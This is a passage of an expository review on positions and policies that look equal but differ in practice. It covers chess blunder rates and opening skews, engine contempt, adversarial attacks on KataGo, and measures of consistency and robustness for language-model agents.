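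People also make large mistakes at very different rates on either side of zero. Regan and Haworth had noticed in a collection of over 150,000 games that players err more when they are behind than when they are ahead by the same amount. Regan, in *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016), found a sharp jump at zero itself. He counted moves that lowered the evaluation by at least 1.5 pawns, a definition of a blunder that relies on the engine and not on a tablebase. A draft of *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* gives the counts for players rated about 2200, using the engine Komodo:

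| Evaluation for the player to move | Positions | Blunders | Blunder rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 to −0.01 | 2,585 | 24 | 0.9% |
| Exactly 0.00 | 4,968 | 100 | 2.0% |
| +0.01 to +0.10 | 2,378 | 12 | 0.5% |

The counts for scores just above and below zero are small, but the difference also appears over a wider range. Players up to a pawn behind blundered on 1.5 per cent of moves, compared with 0.55 per cent for players up to a pawn ahead.

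All three rows of the table would fit inside Park's band, yet the blunder rate varies fourfold between them. Regan suspects that the engine's scoring causes the difference. Many positions scored 0.00 are complicated fights in which neither side can safely avoid repeating moves. If a player who is slightly ahead slips, the game often falls into such a repetition, so the engine records only a small loss. A player who slips from 0.00 has no such draw to fall back on. A commenter's alternative explanation is that a player who is already slightly behind is more likely to be the weaker one or to be having a bad day.

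In his replies, Regan adds that players' average results change smoothly around zero, without the jump seen in blunders. Park's results fit this, since the evaluation hardly predicts them within the band. The jump therefore doesn't explain the skews. It is also a reason for caution in using engine-judged blunders near zero to judge which side has the harder game.

### The disfavoured side thinks longer

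Park used the clock times that Lichess records, because Park had no measure of how good the players' moves were. For each occurrence, Park compared the time spent on the next move with other players' times at the same move number and time control.

At the 71 high-skew positions, players on the disfavoured side took 4.2 seconds on average, and those on the favoured side took 2.5. In nearly neutral positions from the same opening families, the average was 3.2 seconds. The disfavoured side also took long thinks on 12.0 per cent of moves, compared with 5.3 per cent for the favoured side. Across the whole panel, 84 per cent of the effect remained after Park subtracted each player's own average thinking time, so slow players don't account for most of it.

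Time trouble probably doesn't explain why the disfavoured side loses. If it did, the link between thinking time and skew should be stronger in faster games, but it was about the same in blitz, rapid and classical. One or two seconds early in a game are also unlikely to decide the result.

The disfavoured side may take the extra time because its decision is harder. But the favoured side moves faster than players in neutral positions do, as one would expect if it had prepared the line before the game and its opponent had not.

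### Testing six sharpness measures

Park then tested whether engine analysis could have picked out the 71 high-skew positions. The test used six measures: three of how much a position's value depends on a single move, and three of how much the evaluation changes with search depth. Before running the test, Park chose the measures and decided whether a higher or lower value of each would count as sharper. Park compared positions only within opening families that contained both high-skew and other positions.

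| Measure | Separates the 71 from the rest within families? |
|---|---|
| Entropy over the four best moves | Yes, lower in high-skew positions |
| Standard deviation of the evaluation across depths | Yes, higher |
| Range of the evaluation across depths | Yes, higher |
| Gap between first and second move | No |
| Gap between first and fourth move | No, only when comparing across families |
| Change in evaluation at the last step in depth | No |

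The three positive results remain statistically significant after a correction for testing six measures, but the effects are modest. If we draw one high-skew and one ordinary position at random, the high-skew position has lower entropy about 65 per cent of the time and a less stable evaluation about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

For a warning system, 65 per cent is weak. If the entropies of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, flagging the 176 positions with the lowest entropy would catch about 17 of the 71 with a high skew. Nine out of ten flags would be false alarms, though a flagged position would still be more than twice as likely as an average one to have a high skew.

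The result for entropy supports Park's reading of low entropy as a sign of sharpness over Barthelemy's reading of high entropy as difficulty. Entropy separates the positions and the gap between the first two moves doesn't, perhaps because entropy uses all four moves. For example, the three invented positions from the discussion of gaps and spreads have evaluations of 0, −300, −310 and −320; 0, 0, −300 and −310; and four zeros. At Park's settings their entropies are about 0.7, 1.3 and 2 bits, so entropy clearly separates all three, which neither the gap nor the spread does. With only 71 high-skew positions, however, the difference between the measures could also be luck.

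Among the ordinary positions, none of the six measures predicted which had larger skews. Some high-skew positions look quiet, so a player could not avoid them all by avoiding sharp positions. Park's three sharp examples, which include a line of the Englund Gambit, have skews of 8 to 18 points. Park's three quiet examples, from the Giuoco Pianissimo, the Advance Caro-Kann and a Colle set-up, have skews of 8 to 11 points.

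### An advantage has a side, but sharpness usually doesn't

The weak link between sharpness and skew is partly a matter of arithmetic. Skew depends on the *difference* between what the two players lose through their mistakes, whereas most sharpness measures give one number for the whole position. In four invented drawn positions, with a win counted as 1:

| White's average loss from own mistakes | Black's average loss from own mistakes | Total | Skew |
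|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

A perfect measure of total danger would rank the first position highest, although its skew is zero, and would give the last two the same score, although they favour opposite sides. So Park's test shows that the sharpness measures are poor guides to which positions favour one side in practice, not that they fail to detect danger. The measures couldn't have shown which side was favoured in any case.

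Draw rates would be a fairer test of sharpness that favours neither side, because a double-edged position should produce fewer draws. However, only about 4 to 6 per cent of these games were drawn, which leaves little to compare.

To predict skew, a score has to measure each player's difficulty separately, as Barthelemy's asymmetry score for Chess960 does. He finds that White's decisions are slightly harder on average, by 0.26 bits over the first ten moves, but he doesn't compare the score with game results. Park's positions and skews are public, so someone could run that comparison, preferably using expected loss instead of information cost, because expected loss doesn't count harmless choices.

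### Players choose their openings

Players were not assigned to these positions, so differences in preparation could explain the skew. Suppose that the people who enter a certain line as White have usually studied it and play it 50 points above their rating, while Black's players have no such preparation. White will then score about five percentage points more than the ratings predict, even if the position is equally hard for both sides. The skew would appear in group A, in group B and again in June, because the same kind of player enters the line each time. Splitting the accounts rules out an effect of particular people, but not this kind of selection.

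Park's adjustments limit some versions of this explanation. Comparing positions within opening families removes any advantage that a whole family shares. When Park also subtracted each account's usual over- or underperformance, the slope fell from 0.675 to 0.526, so general differences between accounts explain at most about a fifth of the original slope. Neither adjustment removes the effect of a player's special knowledge of one line.

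Chess960 offers a rough comparison, because the starting position is drawn at random and few players can have prepared for it. *Discovering the best Chess960 variation* (2023) found that White's past win rate from a starting position didn't predict its later win rate in Lichess blitz games between players rated 1800 to 2100. However, the later period had only about 500 games per position, which leaves a margin of error of about four points, so the study would have missed most skews of the size Park found.

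*The Best Starting Positions In Freestyle Chess*, by CoachJKane, covers a larger set of games. It uses more than 21 million Chess960 (also called Freestyle) games from Chess.com, with over 20,000 for each starting position. White's score ranged only from 49.5 to 51.7 per cent. If White's true score were 50.5 per cent in every position, chance alone would produce about that range across the 960 positions and put roughly 60 of them below 50 per cent. The actual number was 62. No position had a five-point skew, which would have been obvious in this data.

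This is consistent with preparation causing the skews in ordinary openings. But the two sides in Chess960 start with mirrored pieces and face nearly the same problems. Park's positions arise later, when one side may be attacking and the other defending, so one side's problems could be harder than the other's in ways that don't occur in starting positions.

### What random assignment would settle

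Randomly assigning players to positions and colours and having them play the games out would directly test whether a skew in results comes from the position or from the players who choose it. If the skew remained, the position itself would favour one side among the players in the experiment; otherwise, selection would have produced it.

That experiment would still not explain why the results differ. Some participants will already know the assigned line, and widespread knowledge of a trap may help one side more than the other. An experimenter could ask players what they know, or use positions that are just as level but that hardly anyone has studied.

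Detecting a large skew takes a manageable number of games. An experimenter needs about 750 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point skew in one position at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A typical skew of 1.8 points needs about 5,800. Park has announced a companion study with random assignment, pre-registered so that its plan is on record before the data come in, but the July paper contains no results from it.

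## Game-playing programs: choosing among equal moves and being exploited

Jansen and Haworth studied how a program could choose among equal moves by assuming a fallible opponent, but only in small solved endings. Leela Chess Zero can do something similar in a full game. Version 0.30 added a setting, called contempt, for how much stronger or weaker the opponent is.

### How contempt changes Leela's choice

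Leela can widen its win, draw and loss estimates to suit weaker players, which makes draws rarer. The user then enters the rating difference between the players, called the contempt, and the program shifts the estimates in favour of the stronger side. The search uses these adjusted estimates to choose a move.

Lc0's announcement leaves the formulas to the code, but a simplified version, built on the same curve as the WDL sharpness score, shows the effect. Let μ measure how much better the player stands, and s how uncertain the result is:

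W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s)); L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

The player wins half the time at μ = 1, as on the announcement's scale. The sharpness score is s². Widening multiplies s by a constant. Contempt adds c × s² to μ, where c grows with the player's rating advantage and is negative against a stronger opponent.

Suppose Leela has a quiet move, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and 5 per cent of losing, and a sharp move, with 25 per cent of each. Setting c at an arbitrary 0.5 gives these expected results:

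| | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Wider estimates only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Contempt, weaker opponent (c = 0.5) | 0.508 | 0.585 |
| Contempt, stronger opponent (c = −0.5) | 0.492 | 0.415 |

Contempt breaks this tie because the sharp position gives the better player more chances to win. With contempt, Leela would choose the sharp move against a weaker opponent and the quiet one against a stronger opponent, even if the chosen move had scored slightly worse beforehand. Widening can't break the tie, because it adds as many wins as losses.

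The adjustment depends on how much danger the network estimates. The earlier position in which Black must find ten only moves in a row has a sharpness score of zero, so in this simplified version contempt gives Leela no extra reason to choose it, even though a weaker opponent would very probably lose from there.

Lc0's developers recommend half-strength contempt for preparing openings, as a compromise between the realistic and the objective value of a move, and warn that higher settings gradually lead to overplaying. Contempt doesn't change which moves the network suggests first, so they advise searching at least 10,000 positions to let the adjusted results outweigh those suggestions.

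A separate setting, for games that White must win, counts a draw as a loss. White's two moves are then worth 0.05 and 0.25, so they are no longer tied, even without any assumption about the opponent.

### Tests of contempt

The published trials of Leela's version are mostly demonstrations. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, Sadler describes using it to look for opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower. In the game that *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* analyses, setting the players' strength to 2800 lowered the chance of a draw, and a contempt of 100 then raised the stronger side's winning chances. Both changes follow from how the setting works, so they don't show that the new estimates are more accurate.

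The developers also use contempt when Leela starts a game without one of its pieces. They report reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poor play without a bishop. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, a Leela program that starts without a knight played over 1,800 matches in about three months. That count doesn't show how much of the program's success, if any, comes from contempt.

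Stockfish's developers measured the benefit of their own, simpler version, a setting called contempt that keeps the engine from simplifying too quickly when it is very slightly behind. They tested it against Stockfish 7, which was about 130 Elo points weaker than the then-current engine. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, reports that the gain rose from nothing at a contempt of zero to 30 Elo at 40 centipawns. By the standard rating formula, 30 extra points raise the expected score against such an opponent from about 68 to 71.5 per cent.

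It is less clear whether contempt weakens an engine against an equal opponent. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* (2017) records a match of 83,360 games between Stockfish with the new contempt code and Stockfish without it. The new version won 15,089 games and lost 15,075. But the developers didn't set the default contempt to 20 centipawns until seven weeks later, so the match may have tested the new code with contempt switched off.

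Stockfish's developers later removed contempt, as Birchfield announced on a chess programming forum in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*. One reply said that contempt was meant to score more points against weaker opponents, not to judge positions accurately. A program that people use for analysis has good reason to keep those two aims separate.

### Slack moves in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. A program that maximises its chance of winning will therefore give up points to make a win safer. Suppose it leads by 20 points and can play a move that gives up 4 points but cuts its chance of losing from 2 per cent to 0.5. Such a move, which Go players call slack, is a mistake in terms of points, but it is the better move for winning and makes the position less fragile.

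*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly slack moves can distort an error count. The researchers compared 200 games between human professionals with 200 from computer tournaments. They used the Go program KataGo to evaluate every move, and counted any move that lost more than 3 points as an error. By this count, the programs erred on 21 per cent of moves and the professionals on 5 per cent.

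Much of the difference comes from games that one side had effectively won. The leader plays slack moves, and the losing program, which doesn't resign as a person would, tries hopeless invasions. Cerioli and colleagues therefore cut each game off once either side's winning chance passed 90 per cent:

| | Programs | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all moves | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Error rate, contested part of the game | 2.1% | 4.4% |

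The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves (counting both players' moves). Their error rate was between 5 and 10 per cent from move 80 to 150 and nearly 15 per cent around move 180. The programs' error rate stayed low throughout.

The comparison may make the programs look better than they are. KataGo is similar in design to many of them and may misjudge the same positions. The tournaments also paired programs of very different strength, and uneven games leave the contested range early, so the later moves within that range come mostly from more even pairings. A 3-point threshold misses some decisive errors, because a 1-point error loses the game for a player who is ahead by half a point.

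The study's main subject is a measure of tension in Go. For each position, the researchers add random stones and see which groups and disputed areas change hands together. The more these depend on one another, the higher the tension. Tension peaks in the middle of the game and then falls, while the professionals' error rate keeps rising into the endgame, perhaps because of fatigue or time pressure. The programs played at higher tension than the professionals but made fewer errors. Beginners' games have even higher tension, but it comes from crowded local fights. We therefore can't judge from tension alone how likely a given player is to make a mistake.

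### Engines that play badly on purpose

A researcher who wants many games that contain mistakes could weaken an engine and let it play itself. Nobody prepares or chooses the openings, so the selection problem in Park's data disappears. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,400 such games, played at three strength settings of Stockfish.

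White's most successful first move was the king's pawn at the lowest strength setting, the queen's pawn at the middle one and the king's knight at the highest, but the data don't support the conclusion that the best opening depends on strength. Each opening had only 290 games per setting, which leaves a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, and two of the leads in the study depended on a single game. When the researchers simulated ten openings whose true results typically differed by three points, the observed leader was the true best only 44 per cent of the time. They found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings changed with strength, though their test would have detected a 12-point change in one opening only about 39 per cent of the time.

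More games would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct the error model. At reduced strength, Stockfish scores several moves after a shallow search and adds a random bias that can favour a weaker one. Like Barthelemy's formula, this bias seldom produces a mistake when the search has found a large gap between the moves' scores, even if the best move is hard for a person to see. Flick and colleagues therefore treat their settings as labels, not human ratings. In direct matches the three settings finished in the expected order, but the differences between them didn't fit a single Elo scale.

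Weakened engines are still useful for checking a method, because the experimenter controls the errors. If a fragility score can't predict the results of an engine with known error rates, it is unlikely to do better with people. But success with the engine wouldn't show that the score works for people.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

The errors so far have come from limited skill or deliberate noise, but a very strong program can also have a weakness in its play that ordinary opponents never find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) looked for one by training an attacker against KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it also used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

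The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time and loses the whole ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search, and 973 of 1,000 against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search). KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, while the attacker is so weak in general that amateurs beat it.

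If the players share the colours equally, the game is worth 0.5 to each, so losing 97 per cent of games puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more, out of a maximum of 0.5. Its results against other opponents do not reveal this weakness. Average strength puts no upper limit on exploitability, because positions that rarely arise have little effect on the average.

These positions are also not difficult in general. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that people easily learn to handle them, and a human expert has reproduced several of the attacks by hand. A difficulty score based on human errors would rate the rings as fairly harmless, and one based on KataGo's evaluations would miss them because those evaluations are themselves wrong.

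### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer added hand-made ring positions to the program's training. After this training, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against the network without search and none of 400 against the network with search. But a retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same line of networks in May 2023.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network, since KataGo's convolutional network builds its judgement from small local patterns and might for that reason overlook a large ring. They trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each time, they then trained new attackers:

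| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% (not a ring attack) |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

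More search helps the program under attack. The attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won 27 per cent when the network used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024). The attacker with 81 per cent in the table won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the program it beat.

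The nine rounds of training also show that a failed attack can be misleading. Versions 5, 6 and 8 of the defended program seemed fairly safe because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the last attacker beat every version. If the best attack found wins 10 per cent of games, the program may be sound, or the attacker's training may have got stuck.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the ring attacker, the mixed network cut the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent. It also won more often against ordinary opponents. But the researchers didn't train a new attacker against the network. Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

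KataGo has since become stronger. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announces a new transformer-based KataGo design that misreads complicated fights less often, and the KataGo training site added a very strong new network in April 2026. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which it cautions may inflate them slightly. Neither source reports a trial against a newly trained attacker, so we can't tell from the stronger play whether the weakness has gone. The vision transformer's 78 per cent loss rate is a reason not to assume that changing the network is enough.

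### Policies that tie with each other

KataGo and its attackers differ greatly in general strength. A closer example of the equal-scores problem would be two policies that tie on some measure and then each play the same opponent.

Equilibrium strategies are the purest case, and Farina and Sandholm's refined ones tended to earn more from imperfect programs than ordinary ones did. Bernasconi and colleagues found a much larger difference in poker-like games, where their method cut the average loss across all decision points by orders of magnitude compared with standard solvers. But many of those decision points come up only after a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how much more the strategy would win from a real weak player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent partly against deliberately flawed opponents, so that it learns to recognise a weakness during a session and adapt, though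 an agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent may become exploitable itself.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared two programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays straight from its network. Rubin's program samples possible hidden cards, searches its own plans for the turn, and picks the plan that does best on average. One version won 50.5 per cent of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an attacker against each program in the same way:

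| Program | Attacker's win rate after training |
|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% |
| Search, 16 sampled sets of hidden cards | 61.9% |
| Search, 64 sampled sets | 69.3% |

Part of the 28-point gap between the two programs may reflect unequal strength rather than unequal fragility. The version of the search program that tied with ByteRL used 64 samples and didn't know which cards were in the opponent's deck. The versions under attack did know, and with that knowledge the search program beats ByteRL about 60 per cent of the time. The attacker did better against the version with 64 samples, so sampling more hidden cards didn't make the program safer.

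*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found that rankings can reverse even without an attacker. It trained agents for another card game using several recipes, which differed in how often an agent faced fixed opponents instead of earlier copies of itself. A recipe called A-plus finished near the bottom of a playoff among 20 trained agents, but came first against each of four outsiders (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models). Against all four, it also did better than recipe A, which differs from it in a single training setting.

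The likely reason is that an agent trained mostly on copies of itself learns to beat players who play the way it does, and those are the players it meets in the playoff. *Alpha-Kitten* could check only part of this explanation, because recipe A ran before the researchers began to record how often each agent met fixed opponents. Whatever the cause, the researchers would have discarded the recipe that did best against unfamiliar players if they had relied on the playoff alone.

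## Language-model agents with equal success rates: repeated runs, perturbed runs and audits

The card-game agents in *Alpha-Kitten* swapped ranks when they played unfamiliar opponents. When a language-model agent has no opponent, testers instead repeat the same task, change its instructions or tools, or read the records of successful runs.

### Passing every time

Suppose an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Testers use two averages over the tasks:

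pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. When k is 1, both equal the success rate. For larger k, they also depend on how the agent's successes are spread over the tasks.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports the spread for one agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each and passed 68 per cent of its runs. Two imaginary agents with the same success rate show how different the spread could have been:

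| Agent | Success rate | Tasks passed in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: a 68% chance on every task | 68% | About 7 of 150 |
| Real agent | 68% | 77 of 150 |
| Imaginary: always passes the same 102 tasks | 68% | 102 of 150 |

The real agent never passed 28 of the tasks and had mixed results on only 45. Someone who knew its record on each task could rely on it for about half of the tasks.

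Real agents with similar scores also differ in this way. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In one condition, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each passed 49.0 per cent of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3), but GPT-Sol passed 25.5 per cent all three times and GLM-5.3 passed 31.3 per cent. The agents tied on pass@3, so their average success rates may differ.

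*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents that type commands with agents that click through web pages. The two kinds had about the same success rate, but with GPT-5.4 as the model, the terminal agent had a 45.5 per cent chance of handling all ten variants of a task, compared with 15.2 per cent for the web agent. With the two Claude models, the web agent was more consistent, so the paper doesn't recommend either kind on the basis of consistency. The variants differed in their records and field values, so this is a mild test of robustness as well as of repetition.

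Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task passes c times in n runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run passed:

estimate for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. *AgentWorld* (2026) works out the case of eight passes in ten runs. For k = 8 the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, and the paper reads this as the chance that eight users in a row are served well. But an agent whose true success rate is 80 per cent would serve eight users in a row 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸). The estimate is correct on average over many tasks and very noisy for a single one.

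An agent can also get a perfect record by luck. If its true success rate on a task is 69 per cent, it will pass eight times out of eight about one time in twenty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives an estimated standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be lower than 100 per cent.

The pass mark can also affect rankings when a grader awards partial scores. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks agents by the share of tasks on which all three runs score at least 0.75. Raising the mark to 0.90 changed the ranking noticeably, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the original.

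An agent can also be consistent by failing every time. In one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts. The same failures recurred, so more attempts would help little on such tasks.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues combine repetition with other tests. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a company's rules. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times.

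Their measure of outcome consistency uses the observed pass rate p̂ᵢ on each task:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)² = 1 − 4 × (success rate − average of p̂ᵢ²)

A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. The expanded form on the right shows that this measure ranks agents with the same success rate exactly as the average of p̂ᵢ², a simple estimate of pass^2, does. The first imaginary agent above would score 0.13 and the second 1. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that passes every task half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

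Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

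They measured robustness with the ratios of disturbed to undisturbed success described earlier. Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data changed format. Rewording the request produced much larger differences between models, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to a different web search. On τ-bench, fewer sequences of actions make sense, so rewording does less harm.

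Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for its confidence, from 0 to 100. Calibration compares confidence with results, so answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score covers both:

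Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents each pass 80 per cent of tasks, and only one of them gives its failures low confidence. A person can check that agent's doubtful answers and accept the rest, but has to check everything the other agent does. Calibration has improved in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench most models' confidence was nearly useless for deciding which results to accept.

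The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But an agent that commits a low-severity violation on 8 per cent of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits a high-severity violation on 2 per cent.

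Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability (the average of consistency, predictability and robustness) improved only a little. The models differ in accuracy, and each was tested in a single scaffold per benchmark, so the data are only indirect evidence that equally accurate models differ in reliability.

### Changing one input at a time

*AgentPerturb*, a study by Xu, Han and colleagues from autumn 2026, provides a direct comparison of models with equal success rates. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has long tasks involving several software applications.

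Each perturbation changes the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. It removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or introduces an error. Every task has twelve perturbed versions, one for each combination of these four targets and three types of change. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the goal was the same and that the task could still be solved. If the missing information was essential, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

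In one banking task, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add. The right calculation multiplies earnings of $466 million by the difference between the buyer's own price multiple (17.1) and the multiple paid (4.5), which gives about $5,872 million. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, though the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million.

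All ten models scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks. The average relative loss was 21.8 per cent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 per cent on Toolathlon. Six of the models show how much the losses varied:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
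| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much in perturbed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score and the largest drop. On Toolathlon, three models tied at 32.0, but their scores fell by between 11.6 and 28.1 per cent.

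These differences don't hold from one benchmark to the other. Hunyuan lost a larger share than Qwen on Toolathlon, and Kimi-K3 went from the smallest loss of the ten models to a middle ranking. Scores on a general capability index didn't predict the losses well either. Higher-scoring models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend could be chance.

The most damaging changes also differed between benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures and irrelevant additions did the most harm. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. For Hunyuan, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool or adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because no error message warns the agent. This is plausible, but the comparison rests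 on four lost successes in 19 cases, against one in 19 and one in 23.

Under perturbation, Hunyuan's successful runs also used 73 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on average, and it achieved 44 per cent fewer successes per million tokens. Hunyuan was the only model whose token use was analysed in this way. The median number of tokens per success hardly changed. A few runs in which the agent got caught in loops account for the increase, so a user with a fixed budget or time limit might see more failures than the success rate suggests.

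### Is 64.0 really equal to 64.0?

APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so 64.0 is an average score and may not equal the share of tasks passed. Hunyuan did pass 16 of its 25 clean tasks, or 64 per cent. If Qwen did too, the 95 per cent confidence interval for each model's true success rate runs from about 45 to 80 per cent. If the two results are also independent, the true rates could differ by up to about 27 points in either direction.

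Showing that two agents have equal success rates takes far more data than observing equal scores. The tester first has to decide how small a difference to treat as no difference. Suppose both agents have a true success rate of 64 per cent and the tester wants to show that their rates are within five percentage points of each other. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about 1,600 independent runs per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this.

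Comparing agents task by task can reduce the number of runs needed, because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this for one agent under different settings. It counts the successes on each task under two settings and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to favor one setting. This is a good way to detect a difference, but finding none after a few runs doesn't show that the agents are equal.

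The uncertainty in the clean scores affects the losses too. Xu and colleagues ran each clean task once, and a lucky run makes a model look more fragile than it is, an unlucky run less. If Qwen's true clean score were 50 and Hunyuan's 75, both well inside the interval, their perturbed scores would represent losses of 27 and 28 per cent. The models would then be about equally fragile, and their tie at 64.0 would be due to chance.

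Each model's perturbed score comes from 300 runs, but these are twelve versions of the same 25 tasks. The difference between 54.1 and 36.4 is more than four standard errors if all 300 runs are independent, and only 1.3 if the twelve versions of a task always succeed or fail together. The true figure is somewhere in between. Qwen probably does worse on perturbed tasks, but the data don't show how much of this is due to fragility and how much to lower ability that the clean test missed. Running each clean task twelve times as well would make it much easier to tell.

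The general finding that perturbation lowers scores is much better supported. The perturbed score was lower than the clean score in all twenty comparisons, whereas we would expect it to be higher in about half of them if perturbation had no effect.

### Rephrasing and tool faults together

In real use, an agent can face an oddly worded request and a failing tool at once. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested this combination with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The milder rewordings swapped synonyms, changed date formats or reordered the user's conditions. The stronger ones also paraphrased the request and added distractions or corrections. In the runs with faults, roughly one tool call in six timed out, hit a rate limit, or returned incomplete or outdated data.

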